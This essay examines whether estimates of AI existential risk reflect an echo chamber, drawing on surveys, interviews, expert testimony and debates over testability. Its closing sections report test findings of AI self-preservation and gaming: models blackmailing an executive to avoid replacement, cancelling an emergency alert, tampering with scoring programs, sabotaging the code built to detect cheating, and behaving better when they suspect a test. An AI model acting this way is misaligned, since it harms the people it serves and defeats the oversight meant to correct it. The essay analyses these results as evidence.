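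Commenters on the Forum disagreed about how to interpret that last difference. One asked whether the concerned group trusts long arguments on every subject or only on AI, since the second would look like special pleading. Another thought the difference came from the positions themselves, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why the past is a poor guide, while a sceptic can point to the past.

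A third commenter accepted that explanation but thought it did not help the concerned group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. The commenter called the failure to move capable forecasters "an extremely strong signal" against the case, and would have felt quite differently if those forecasters had all raised their estimates to 1% or 2%.

The way the sceptics were recruited makes their responses much weaker evidence about whether the case for AI doom is sound. The Institute chose people who had already heard months of discussion in 2022 and whose estimates had stayed below 1%, so the group excluded anyone the tournament had persuaded. Suppose a sound case would move 40% of ordinary sceptics above 5%, and a flawed case would move 5% of them. If none of 11 ordinary sceptics moved that far, the result would favour the flawed case by about 160 to 1. But among people who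 had already resisted the case once, the figures might be 10% and 3%, and the same result would favour the flawed case by only 2.3 to 1. Both calculations treat the 11 as independent, although they talked to one another for eight weeks.

Other scholars who collaborate with their opponents don't often switch sides either. In these projects, called *adversarial collaborations*, rivals agree on how to test their dispute. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Participants rarely abandoned their original theories, so the 2023 stalemate is weak evidence of anything peculiar to AI.

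### One argument for 500 Americans

Members of the public have less of a position to defend. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal survey of Americans recruited through an online service. About 570 people took part over four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. They estimated how likely very advanced AI, if humanity developed it, was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment by any date. Each then read one of 11 short arguments and answered again.

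In the main round, 20% of participants (roughly 100 people) raised their estimates, 15% (roughly 75) lowered them and 65% did not change them. If moves in either direction were equally likely, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 6% of the time. The average increase was about 1.3 percentage points.

Participants' initial estimates were high, with an average of 24% and a median of 11%, so they were not typical sceptics. Those who chose between ranges, including "below 1%", gave much lower estimates than those who typed a number or moved a slider.

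The arguments fell into a rough order by how much they raised estimates:

| Effect on estimates | Arguments |
|---|---|
| Largest increase | Ordinary human processes getting out of hand: human goals that conflict with the common good, catastrophic tools, the speed of change |
| Smaller increase | New agents: AI as a second intelligent species, capable systems with the wrong goals, human inferiority |
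| Near the bottom | AI as a black box, large impacts in general, interactions among many AI systems, and the control text |
| Worst | Expert opinion |

The control text argued that AI might contribute substantially to making music, but it had the same heading as the others, which described it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. Participants rated it the third most compelling argument, although it was the third worst at raising their estimates of doom. A commenter suggested that they might have found it a good argument about music. Either way, people's ratings of how compelling an argument is are a poor guide to whether it changes their estimates.

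The appeal to expert opinion failed because many participants already had higher estimates than the experts. The text told participants that experts gave human extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%", so deferring to the experts would have lowered those estimates. Public statements about expert concern can therefore reassure people who were already more worried than the experts.

In the first round of the survey, each argument came with counterarguments underneath, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. Estimates rose overall in two later rounds without the counterarguments. If those who changed their estimates were equally likely to raise or lower them, a 21–7 split would occur only about 1% of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But the first round had only 40 participants, and the comparison is between separate rounds, not randomly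 assigned groups.

The same case for danger seems to have raised or lowered people's estimates depending on whether they also saw the objections, as Sempere's worry about one-sided arguments would predict. This doesn't mean the objections were good, because the results for the control text show that people's reactions depended only loosely on an argument's content. A reader of the AI Impacts post proposed adding a reply to each counterargument, but admitted that this might reverse the effect again.

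Studies that ask people whether they feel more worried can produce much larger effects. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 52% of participants reported becoming moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence. People can sincerely report more concern without changing their probability estimates, and they can tell from the question which change the researcher is looking for.

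### Interviews with AI researchers

*Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) discusses a better sample of people who had not sought out the arguments. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, 92 of them were randomly selected from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences. The invitation asked about the benefits and risks of AI but did not mention AI safety, which should have limited the tendency to attract people who were already concerned. But Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% replied, and that those who did tended to be sociable, helpful or interested in the payment.

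Gates explained two arguments and asked the researchers for their opinions. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to prevent people from shutting them off or limiting them, and that this is also dangerous. At some point, 55 of the 95 researchers who answered about the first argument called it valid, and 55 of the 91 who answered about the second called that one valid.

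Those shares, 58% and 60%, are close to the 60% that the invented audience in Trammell's model accepted in each round. They are generous, because the analysis counted anyone who ever called an argument valid, even if they rejected it elsewhere in the conversation. At least 18 people both accepted and rejected the first argument, and at least 15 did so for the second. If these people are not counted as calling the argument valid, the shares fall to at most 39% and 44%.

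Prior exposure to AI alignment made only a modest difference. A little over half of the people who had not heard of it before accepted the first argument, and they made up 30 of the 55 who did. So the basic premises also persuade some people who have not joined the AI safety community. But the researchers judged individual arguments and gave no probability of extinction, and someone can accept both arguments and still expect engineers to solve the problem in time. Many of those who rejected the arguments said they expected engineers to do so, or expected testing and human oversight to catch dangerous behaviour.

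In the interviews, researchers who accepted both arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities (a correlation of 0.37) and to have more influential publications. This gives some support to the defenders of high estimates, since it may mean that more careful people find the case more convincing. However, Gates examined many relationships without correcting for the number of tests, and success in machine learning may not make someone better at judging arguments about the long-term future.

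Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers and 82 answered. Forty-two (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 had taken some new action at work because of it. None of the 12 had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview.

The email did not ask which way people's beliefs had changed, so the 51% is not a persuasion rate. About 45% of those who had called the first argument valid reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the rest. The unconvinced researchers may have become more worried or developed better objections. Some may also have given their interviewer a polite answer.

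### An audience that chose to come

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who had sought out the subject. In March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin then put common objections to him, and the audience asked questions. The event lasted about an hour. Attendees estimated the chance that AI would ever cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

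Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3. Their odds beforehand were already about three times those implied by the 24% average in the AI Impacts survey. The comparison is loose because the wording and dates differed, but who attended probably affected the final average more than what Soares told them.

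The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, and the group's average rose by 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

Before the event, the more familiar attendees did not give noticeably higher estimates than the others. They should have if the experts had permanently raised their estimates when they first heard the arguments. Either the effect fades as people learn more, or the newcomers who chose to attend were unusually worried to begin with. Kestin and Soares can't distinguish between these explanations because they collected the second set of answers straight after the talk. Some attendees may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

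### What a random-assignment study would need

These results are compatible. Many researchers accept the main premises when they first hear them, newcomers may become more worried after a persuasive talk, and forecasters who have already rejected the case keep their views. None of this research shows how 80 hours of study would affect the views of someone with no settled opinion, which is the experience defenders of high estimates appeal to.

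A decisive study would recruit such people with an invitation that doesn't mention AI risk, as Gates did, and pay enough for far more than 5% to accept. Before anyone knew which material they would get, each participant would give an independent impression of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and a separate one for permanent disempowerment. The organisers would then assign people at random:

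| Material | What the change in estimates would measure |
|---|---|
| The case for danger | How far it persuades people who did not seek it out |
| The case against | How far well-developed objections lower estimates |
| Both cases, with replies | Where people end up when they hear both sides properly |
| An equally polished case for a danger that specialists have ruled out | How much skilful writing persuades people whether or not it is true |
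| A subject unrelated to AI | How much estimates drift without any argument |

The case against danger would take the most preparation. Using the existing objections would reproduce the imbalance that Sempere suspected. A team of capable sceptics would need months to write new ones, and the worried side would need a chance to answer them.

The number of participants needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose people's odds typically change by a factor of 4.5 during the experiment for reasons unrelated to what they read. About 75 people in each group would then give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Five groups of that size would cost $750,000 in wages if each person were paid $50 an hour for 40 hours. Detecting a change as small as the one at Harvard would take about 510 people per group. But if studying the arguments were enough by itself to move people from 3% to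 the concerned forecasters' 20%, their odds would rise eightfold, and about ten people per group would be enough to detect it.

The organisers would have to include everyone they assigned in the results, even those who stopped reading. If they counted only the people who finished, those who found the case for danger absurd could drop out, and the study would reproduce the selection it was meant to remove. Half of each group could study alone while the other half met weekly, which would separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of other people's opinions. Someone with no stake in the answer should collect the final estimates, once at the end and again a year later.

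Such a trial would measure how persuasive the arguments are, not whether they are true. The organisers could get a little evidence about their truth by also asking readers to forecast AI developments over the next two years. If the material on danger raised readers' estimates of the risk of extinction and also made their forecasts more accurate, that would be some reason to think they had learned something about AI. If it raised the estimates but left accuracy unchanged, the case for danger would look more like the polished case for a danger that does not exist.

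## AI researchers, late converts and test results as independent evidence

Defenders of high estimates can also answer the echo chamber critique with evidence from outside the community. If people who never joined it reach similar conclusions, recruitment and deference can't be the whole explanation. Defenders point to surveys of ordinary AI researchers, to two pioneers of the field who became worried late in their careers, and to tests in which AI models misbehave.

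### What 2,778 researchers answered

In October 2023, AI Impacts emailed everyone it could find who had published the year before at any of six leading AI venues. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the answers of the 2,778 who took part. Each person received one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

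| Cause and deadline in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on the question. Almost everyone also answered a broader question about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task. The median probability they gave for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5%, and 38% of them gave at least 10%.

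These answers are close to the moderate estimates inside effective altruism, so moderate concern is not confined to the movement. They give much less support to estimates of 80%, because only about one respondent in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more.

In the second row of the table, the estimates for extinction from losing control of AI are also higher than those for extinction from AI by any route. That is inconsistent, because the second category includes the first, though no individual respondent made this mistake. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and the gap between the two means is unlikely to be due to chance. Adding a few words that name a specific danger seems to have doubled the median estimate.

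### Who answered the survey

*Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace 2024) drew responses from about 15% of the researchers who received the invitation. When Grace presented the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader called lilly objected that unconcerned researchers had probably ignored the email. Paul Christiano asked in reply how large this bias could be.

Suppose that 40% of respondents give at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and call them the worried. If worried researchers were more likely to respond than the others, their true share among all researchers is lower:

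| Worried researchers' chance of responding, relative to the others' | True share of worried researchers |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds as high | 50% |
| The same | 40% |
| 1.5 times as high | 31% |
| 2 times as high | 25% |
| 3 times as high | 18% |

In the last row, 182 of every 1,000 researchers are worried. If 30% of them and 10% of the other 818 respond, the survey has about 55 worried respondents and 82 others, so 40% of respondents are worried.

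Christiano thought a factor of three was implausibly large. The invitation described the survey as about AI progress and did not mention risk, so he saw no obvious way for opinions about risk to have such a strong effect. He also said that even a factor of two would raise a serious "piranha problem", a term statisticians use for the implausibility of many separate influences all having large effects on the same behaviour. If a view only loosely related to the invitation could double a person's chance of replying, dozens of other traits presumably could too, and their effects would obscure one another.

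His third reason was that the largest measured differences in response rates were around 1.5-fold. Grace and colleagues looked up 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average researcher, women 66% as likely, and people with at least 1,000 citations 69% as likely. Christiano was also unsure which way the bias ran, so he guessed that the true share of worried researchers might be 30% or 50%.

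Lilly replied that a 15% response rate cannot rule out serious bias, and that many medical journals won't publish surveys with rates below 60%. The people who answered were probably younger, more often academics, and more likely to know the earlier surveys. Two computer science professors she knew had also found their colleagues less worried than the results suggested. She described herself as immersed in effective altruism and inclined to want the results to be true, which makes her doubts more credible, but she didn't estimate the size of the bias.

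At least one researcher, Thomas Dietterich, declined to take the survey because of its questions. Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI society, told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer". For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything.

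People like Dietterich could have only a limited effect on the result. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. Even if all of them would have given less than 10%, including them would lower the share giving at least 10% from 40% to 34%. A bigger bias would have to come from people who never opened the survey, and most of them had little idea what it would ask.

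Non-response affects the median even less than it affects the share of worried people. If the worried were three times as likely to respond as the unworried, the true median would be the answer now at the 37th percentile. Excluding every worried respondent would lower it to the answer at the 30th percentile, which is probably still 1% or more. The median could fall further if, among the unworried, people who said 0% were also less likely to respond than people who said 5%. But only a very strong bias of that kind would bring it down to the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100, and part of the gap between the two groups exists because the researchers' questions also covered disempowerment.

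Kestin and Soares adapted the first question in the table for a Harvard audience that knew the subject of their talk in advance. The median answer before the talk was about 50%, compared with 5% among the researchers, a 19-fold difference in odds. They had changed the wording slightly and two years had passed, but self-selection must explain much of the difference. AI Impacts' vague invitation was a sensible precaution against such self-selection.

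### Little thought and little deference

AI Impacts has a better defence against the charge that worried people drove the result. Respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans also gave a median estimate of 5%. For them, the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. They are unlikely to have answered the survey to warn others about AI risk, and they can't have absorbed much of the effective altruist literature.

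These researchers also can't have weighed the arguments. Christiano made this point himself, and considered it a larger complication than non-response. He thought typical researchers had not considered the effects of AI very seriously, and that they intuitively found a range of bad outcomes plausible. Someone who has never studied the question may answer 5% only because they can't rule it out. Sempere's readers suspected the same of moderate effective altruists.

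AI Impacts replies that someone whose true estimate was one in a million would naturally type 0% or 1%, not 5%. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show that people who type 5% would defend that figure over 1% or 20%.

Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a higher median, 9%. They are better informed but also more likely to have encountered the community's arguments, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have thought about the subject because they were already concerned. Their answers may therefore not be independent of the community's views, while the survey's independent answers come from people who know little about the question.

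Public discussion could have influenced everyone by late 2023, since two widely publicised open letters about AI risk had appeared that year. But AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, also found a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes, so AI researchers had this level of concern long before chatbots and the letters made the subject famous.

### Selection for optimism

Selection could also have lowered the researchers' estimates, since people who expect AI to kill everyone may avoid building it. In the survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman machines were more likely than bad ones.

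This bias could be as large as the one lilly described. Suppose 40% of AI researchers are worried, and that worry halves a person's chance of entering or staying in the field. Then 57% of the equally able people who might have become AI researchers would be worried. If worry also doubled a researcher's chance of answering the survey, the two biases would cancel out, and 57% of respondents would be worried, the same share as in the wider group.

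Nobody has measured how much worry about AI's dangers affects who enters the field. The effect was probably weak before 2015 or so, when few students had heard that AI might be dangerous. Pay doesn't seem to have much effect on researchers' estimates, because those in industry and those in universities both gave a median of 5%. If industry salaries made researchers more optimistic, the industry median should be lower, although professional pride may make both groups optimistic regardless of pay.

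The people who write the survey questions are selected too. AI Impacts, which wrote them, has received money from Open Philanthropy and other funders associated with effective altruism. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that the survey left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, whose members might well have named other dangers. She also suspected that senior people who get a lot of email were less likely to answer. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher, took part and later regretted it because the questions asked about extinction without saying how it would happen.

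### Later surveys

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it was still describing the results as "coming soon". A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,200 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI and 9% saw the reverse. The team also asked what worried the researchers most, and about 3% gave priority to existential risk. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents this as very different from the story in the headlines.

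The two surveys do not necessarily conflict, because someone can put human extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. In AI Impacts' survey, 86% of respondents said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The London survey shows that extinction is rarely researchers' main concern, but not how likely they think it is. Its response rate was only 4%, so a critic who rejects AI Impacts' figures because of non-response should not rely on the London ones.

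Opinion may have moved since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions and samples differ, so these figures only suggest a rise. People can also want a slower pace because of jobs or warfare, and a preference about policy can't be converted into a probability of extinction.

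### Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio both began warning that AI could cause human extinction. Neither had built his career on AI risk, and accepting the danger meant admitting that their life's work might contribute to a disaster. Few people would have predicted their change of mind, so it deserves more weight than another warning from someone who has worked in AI safety since the start of their career.

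When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer believed this. He explained that language models seemed to hold far more knowledge than any person, with far fewer connections than a human brain. He also argued that thousands of copies of a model can pool what each has learned, which people can do only slowly, by talking and writing.

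Bengio says ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his mind. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, and came to think it might take only years. He has also said that when he thought about his young grandson, he could no longer treat the danger as an abstract question.

The late converts' reasons are mostly about the speed of AI progress, which they are very well qualified to judge. They had helped invent the technology and could assess it without relying on anyone from LessWrong.

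Hinton and Bengio are less independent on whether people will keep control. Hinton was discussing the subject with Nick Bostrom as early as 2015. The *New Yorker* reported that year that he didn't expect human-level AI before about 2070, but he told the magazine that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. In recent talks he has argued that an AI with almost any goal will seek more control as a means to it. AI safety writers developed this idea, which is known as instrumental convergence. In 2017 Bengio signed a set of AI principles from a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk. He says he began reading more about AI safety after ChatGPT appeared.

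Their judgement still has some value despite this history, since both men are capable of rejecting a bad argument. But a reader who has already counted the argument for instrumental convergence as evidence shouldn't count it again because Hinton repeats it.

Their testimony about timing can still matter a good deal. Suppose a reader gives superhuman AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2050 and thinks it would then have a 20% chance of causing human extinction, which makes the overall risk of extinction from such AI 6%. If Hinton and Bengio use their independent knowledge to persuade the reader to raise only the first figure, to 80%, the overall risk nearly triples to 16%, even though they have added nothing to the argument about control.

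Hinton's best-known figure, 10% to 20%, also partly reflects other people's views. He said in 2024 that his own view of the risk was above 50%, but that he gave a lower number because others thought the danger was smaller. Deference therefore lowered his estimate, the opposite of what one would expect from the critique. An average of independent impressions should include his figure of above 50%, while an average of estimates that take other people's views into account should include the 10% to 20%.

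Hinton and Bengio are also not fully independent witnesses, since they have known each other for decades and draw on much of the same evidence. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their two opinions are worth about 1.3 independent ones.

Selection also affects which experts get cited, because a famous scientist who becomes alarmed about AI makes headlines around the world, while one who looks into the matter and stays calm does not. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and knows the same technology, remains a prominent sceptic. Anyone who cites Hinton and Bengio should also mention him.

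People can also mistake a prominent insider for an outside witness. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, September 2026) quoted Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano's technical achievements are real, but he has worked on AI safety for years. His warning may be well founded, though it does not come from outside the community.

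### The charge that doom cannot be tested

Sempere had told Bensinger that experiments would change his mind even if the people presenting them were selected. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who co-founded Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate work, deny that the case for doom has any such support. Their *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) is a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say the book relies on parables and an analogy with evolution, and that its theory makes no clear predictions about AI systems weaker than the ones that would kill everyone. They call this way of arguing closer to theology than to science, much as Sempere's colleagues compared it to apologetics.

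Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence in an online appendix, which lists cases of AI models blackmailing people, cheating on coding tasks, praising Hitler or encouraging users' delusions. They say that a theory of "alien drives" predicts these cases. Barnett and colleagues answer that every item is recognisably human behaviour, and rare. Millions of people use AI every day and hardly ever catch it plotting. Developers have also made language models far more obedient since the first versions by releasing them and fixing problems as they appeared.

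The founders are a selected group too, since people who expected automation to end in extinction would be unlikely to start such a company. They open the essay by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. As with the AI safety researchers, selection doesn't make them wrong.

When the essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026, one commenter replied that AI doesn't need alien motives to be dangerous, because even a single human with superhuman intelligence and ordinary selfishness would be alarming. This is a good argument that people could lose control of AI, but a weaker argument that AI would cause extinction, because human tyrants usually want living subjects. Evidence that AI misbehaves in human ways could therefore raise estimates of the chance of a takeover and lower estimates of the chance that a takeover would kill everyone.

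Another commenter said that some dangers can't appear until AI is very capable, so it is unreasonable to demand examples now. The commenter added that sceptics dismiss the examples that do exist as artificial. Other defenders have argued that the charge of unfalsifiability applies to optimists as well as pessimists, because if both expect the same behaviour from AI up to the point of takeover, no earlier test can refute either side.

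That is logically true, but it leaves the pessimists less able to persuade outsiders. A reader who starts with a 1% estimate of AI doom and sees only results that both sides predicted should stay at 1%.

### Three findings from 2025

The misbehaviour on the appendix's list is better documented than the essay suggests. In June 2025, Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several companies. In one scenario, a model managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most capable model, threatened to expose the affair in 96% of trials. In a more contrived version, most of the models cancelled an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life.

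The same month, METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at AI research tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scored its work. When METR asked o3 whether the user wanted this behaviour, its answer was no every time.

In November 2025, Anthropic described an experiment on how such cheating spreads. Researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. In about 12% of trials, it sabotaged code that researchers would have used to detect cheating. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of the wider misbehaviour.

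These results bear on some steps in the case for doom and not on others:

| Step | Support from the three findings |
|---|---|
| Training can produce behaviour that developers don't want | Strong |
| A model may harm people to avoid being replaced | Some, in invented scenarios |
| Bad behaviour learned in one setting can spread to others | Some, though a simple remedy mostly worked |
| More capable AI will have lasting goals that conflict with human ones | Little |
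| Developers will fail to fix this before AI is too powerful to correct | Almost none |
| Such an AI could defeat humanity, and would kill everyone | None |

The first step was never very controversial. A Forum commenter pointed out that researchers had seen similar cheating decades earlier. In a 1998 experiment, a program that earned rewards for riding a simulated bicycle towards a target learned to ride in circles, because nothing penalised it for riding away again. A modern model gaming its score is therefore little evidence for Yudkowsky's theory in particular, since people with no fear of extinction expected that too.

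Strong evidence for the early steps alone cannot raise an estimate above the probability given to the later steps. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that advanced AI will seek power against its developers' wishes and, if it does, a 20% chance that this will lead to human extinction by 2100. The overall estimate is 10%. If tests convinced the reader that the first step was certain, the estimate would rise to 20%. To reach 80%, the reader would need equally good evidence about the later steps, which no laboratory can safely provide by experiment.

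### How researchers choose the tests

Experiments are still partly subject to selection, because researchers choose which ones to run. Those looking for dangerous behaviour create situations likely to produce it, and a test in which a model accepts being replaced attracts little attention. In Anthropic's blackmail experiments, the researchers deliberately gave the models few good options, and they said they had not seen this kind of blackmail in real use.

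METR's results show how much the choice of tasks matters. The o3 model cheated in 30% of attempts at the AI research tasks, but METR caught it cheating in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the difference was probably because the model could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks. An alarmed writer and a relaxed one could quote accurate figures for the same model that differ by a factor of about 40.

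A high rate of some behaviour in one unusual scenario is therefore good evidence that a model can behave that way, but poor evidence of how often it will. Rare behaviour may still be enough for an argument about extinction. If millions of copies of a powerful model are at work, behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 tasks will occur many times a day.

The everyday experience that Barnett and colleagues cite is selected in the other direction. Someone asking for a recipe gives an AI no reason or means to seize power, so millions of such conversations are weak evidence of what it would do if it had both. Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the trials where it said it thought the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was probably being tested.

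Optimists and pessimists could reduce both kinds of selection by agreeing on a set of tests before anyone runs them. Each side would contribute half of the scenarios and write down how often it expects a model to misbehave in each. An outside group would test new models on all the scenarios and publish every result. The forecasts would also show whether the two sides disagree about how present systems behave, or only about what happens once AI becomes too powerful to correct.
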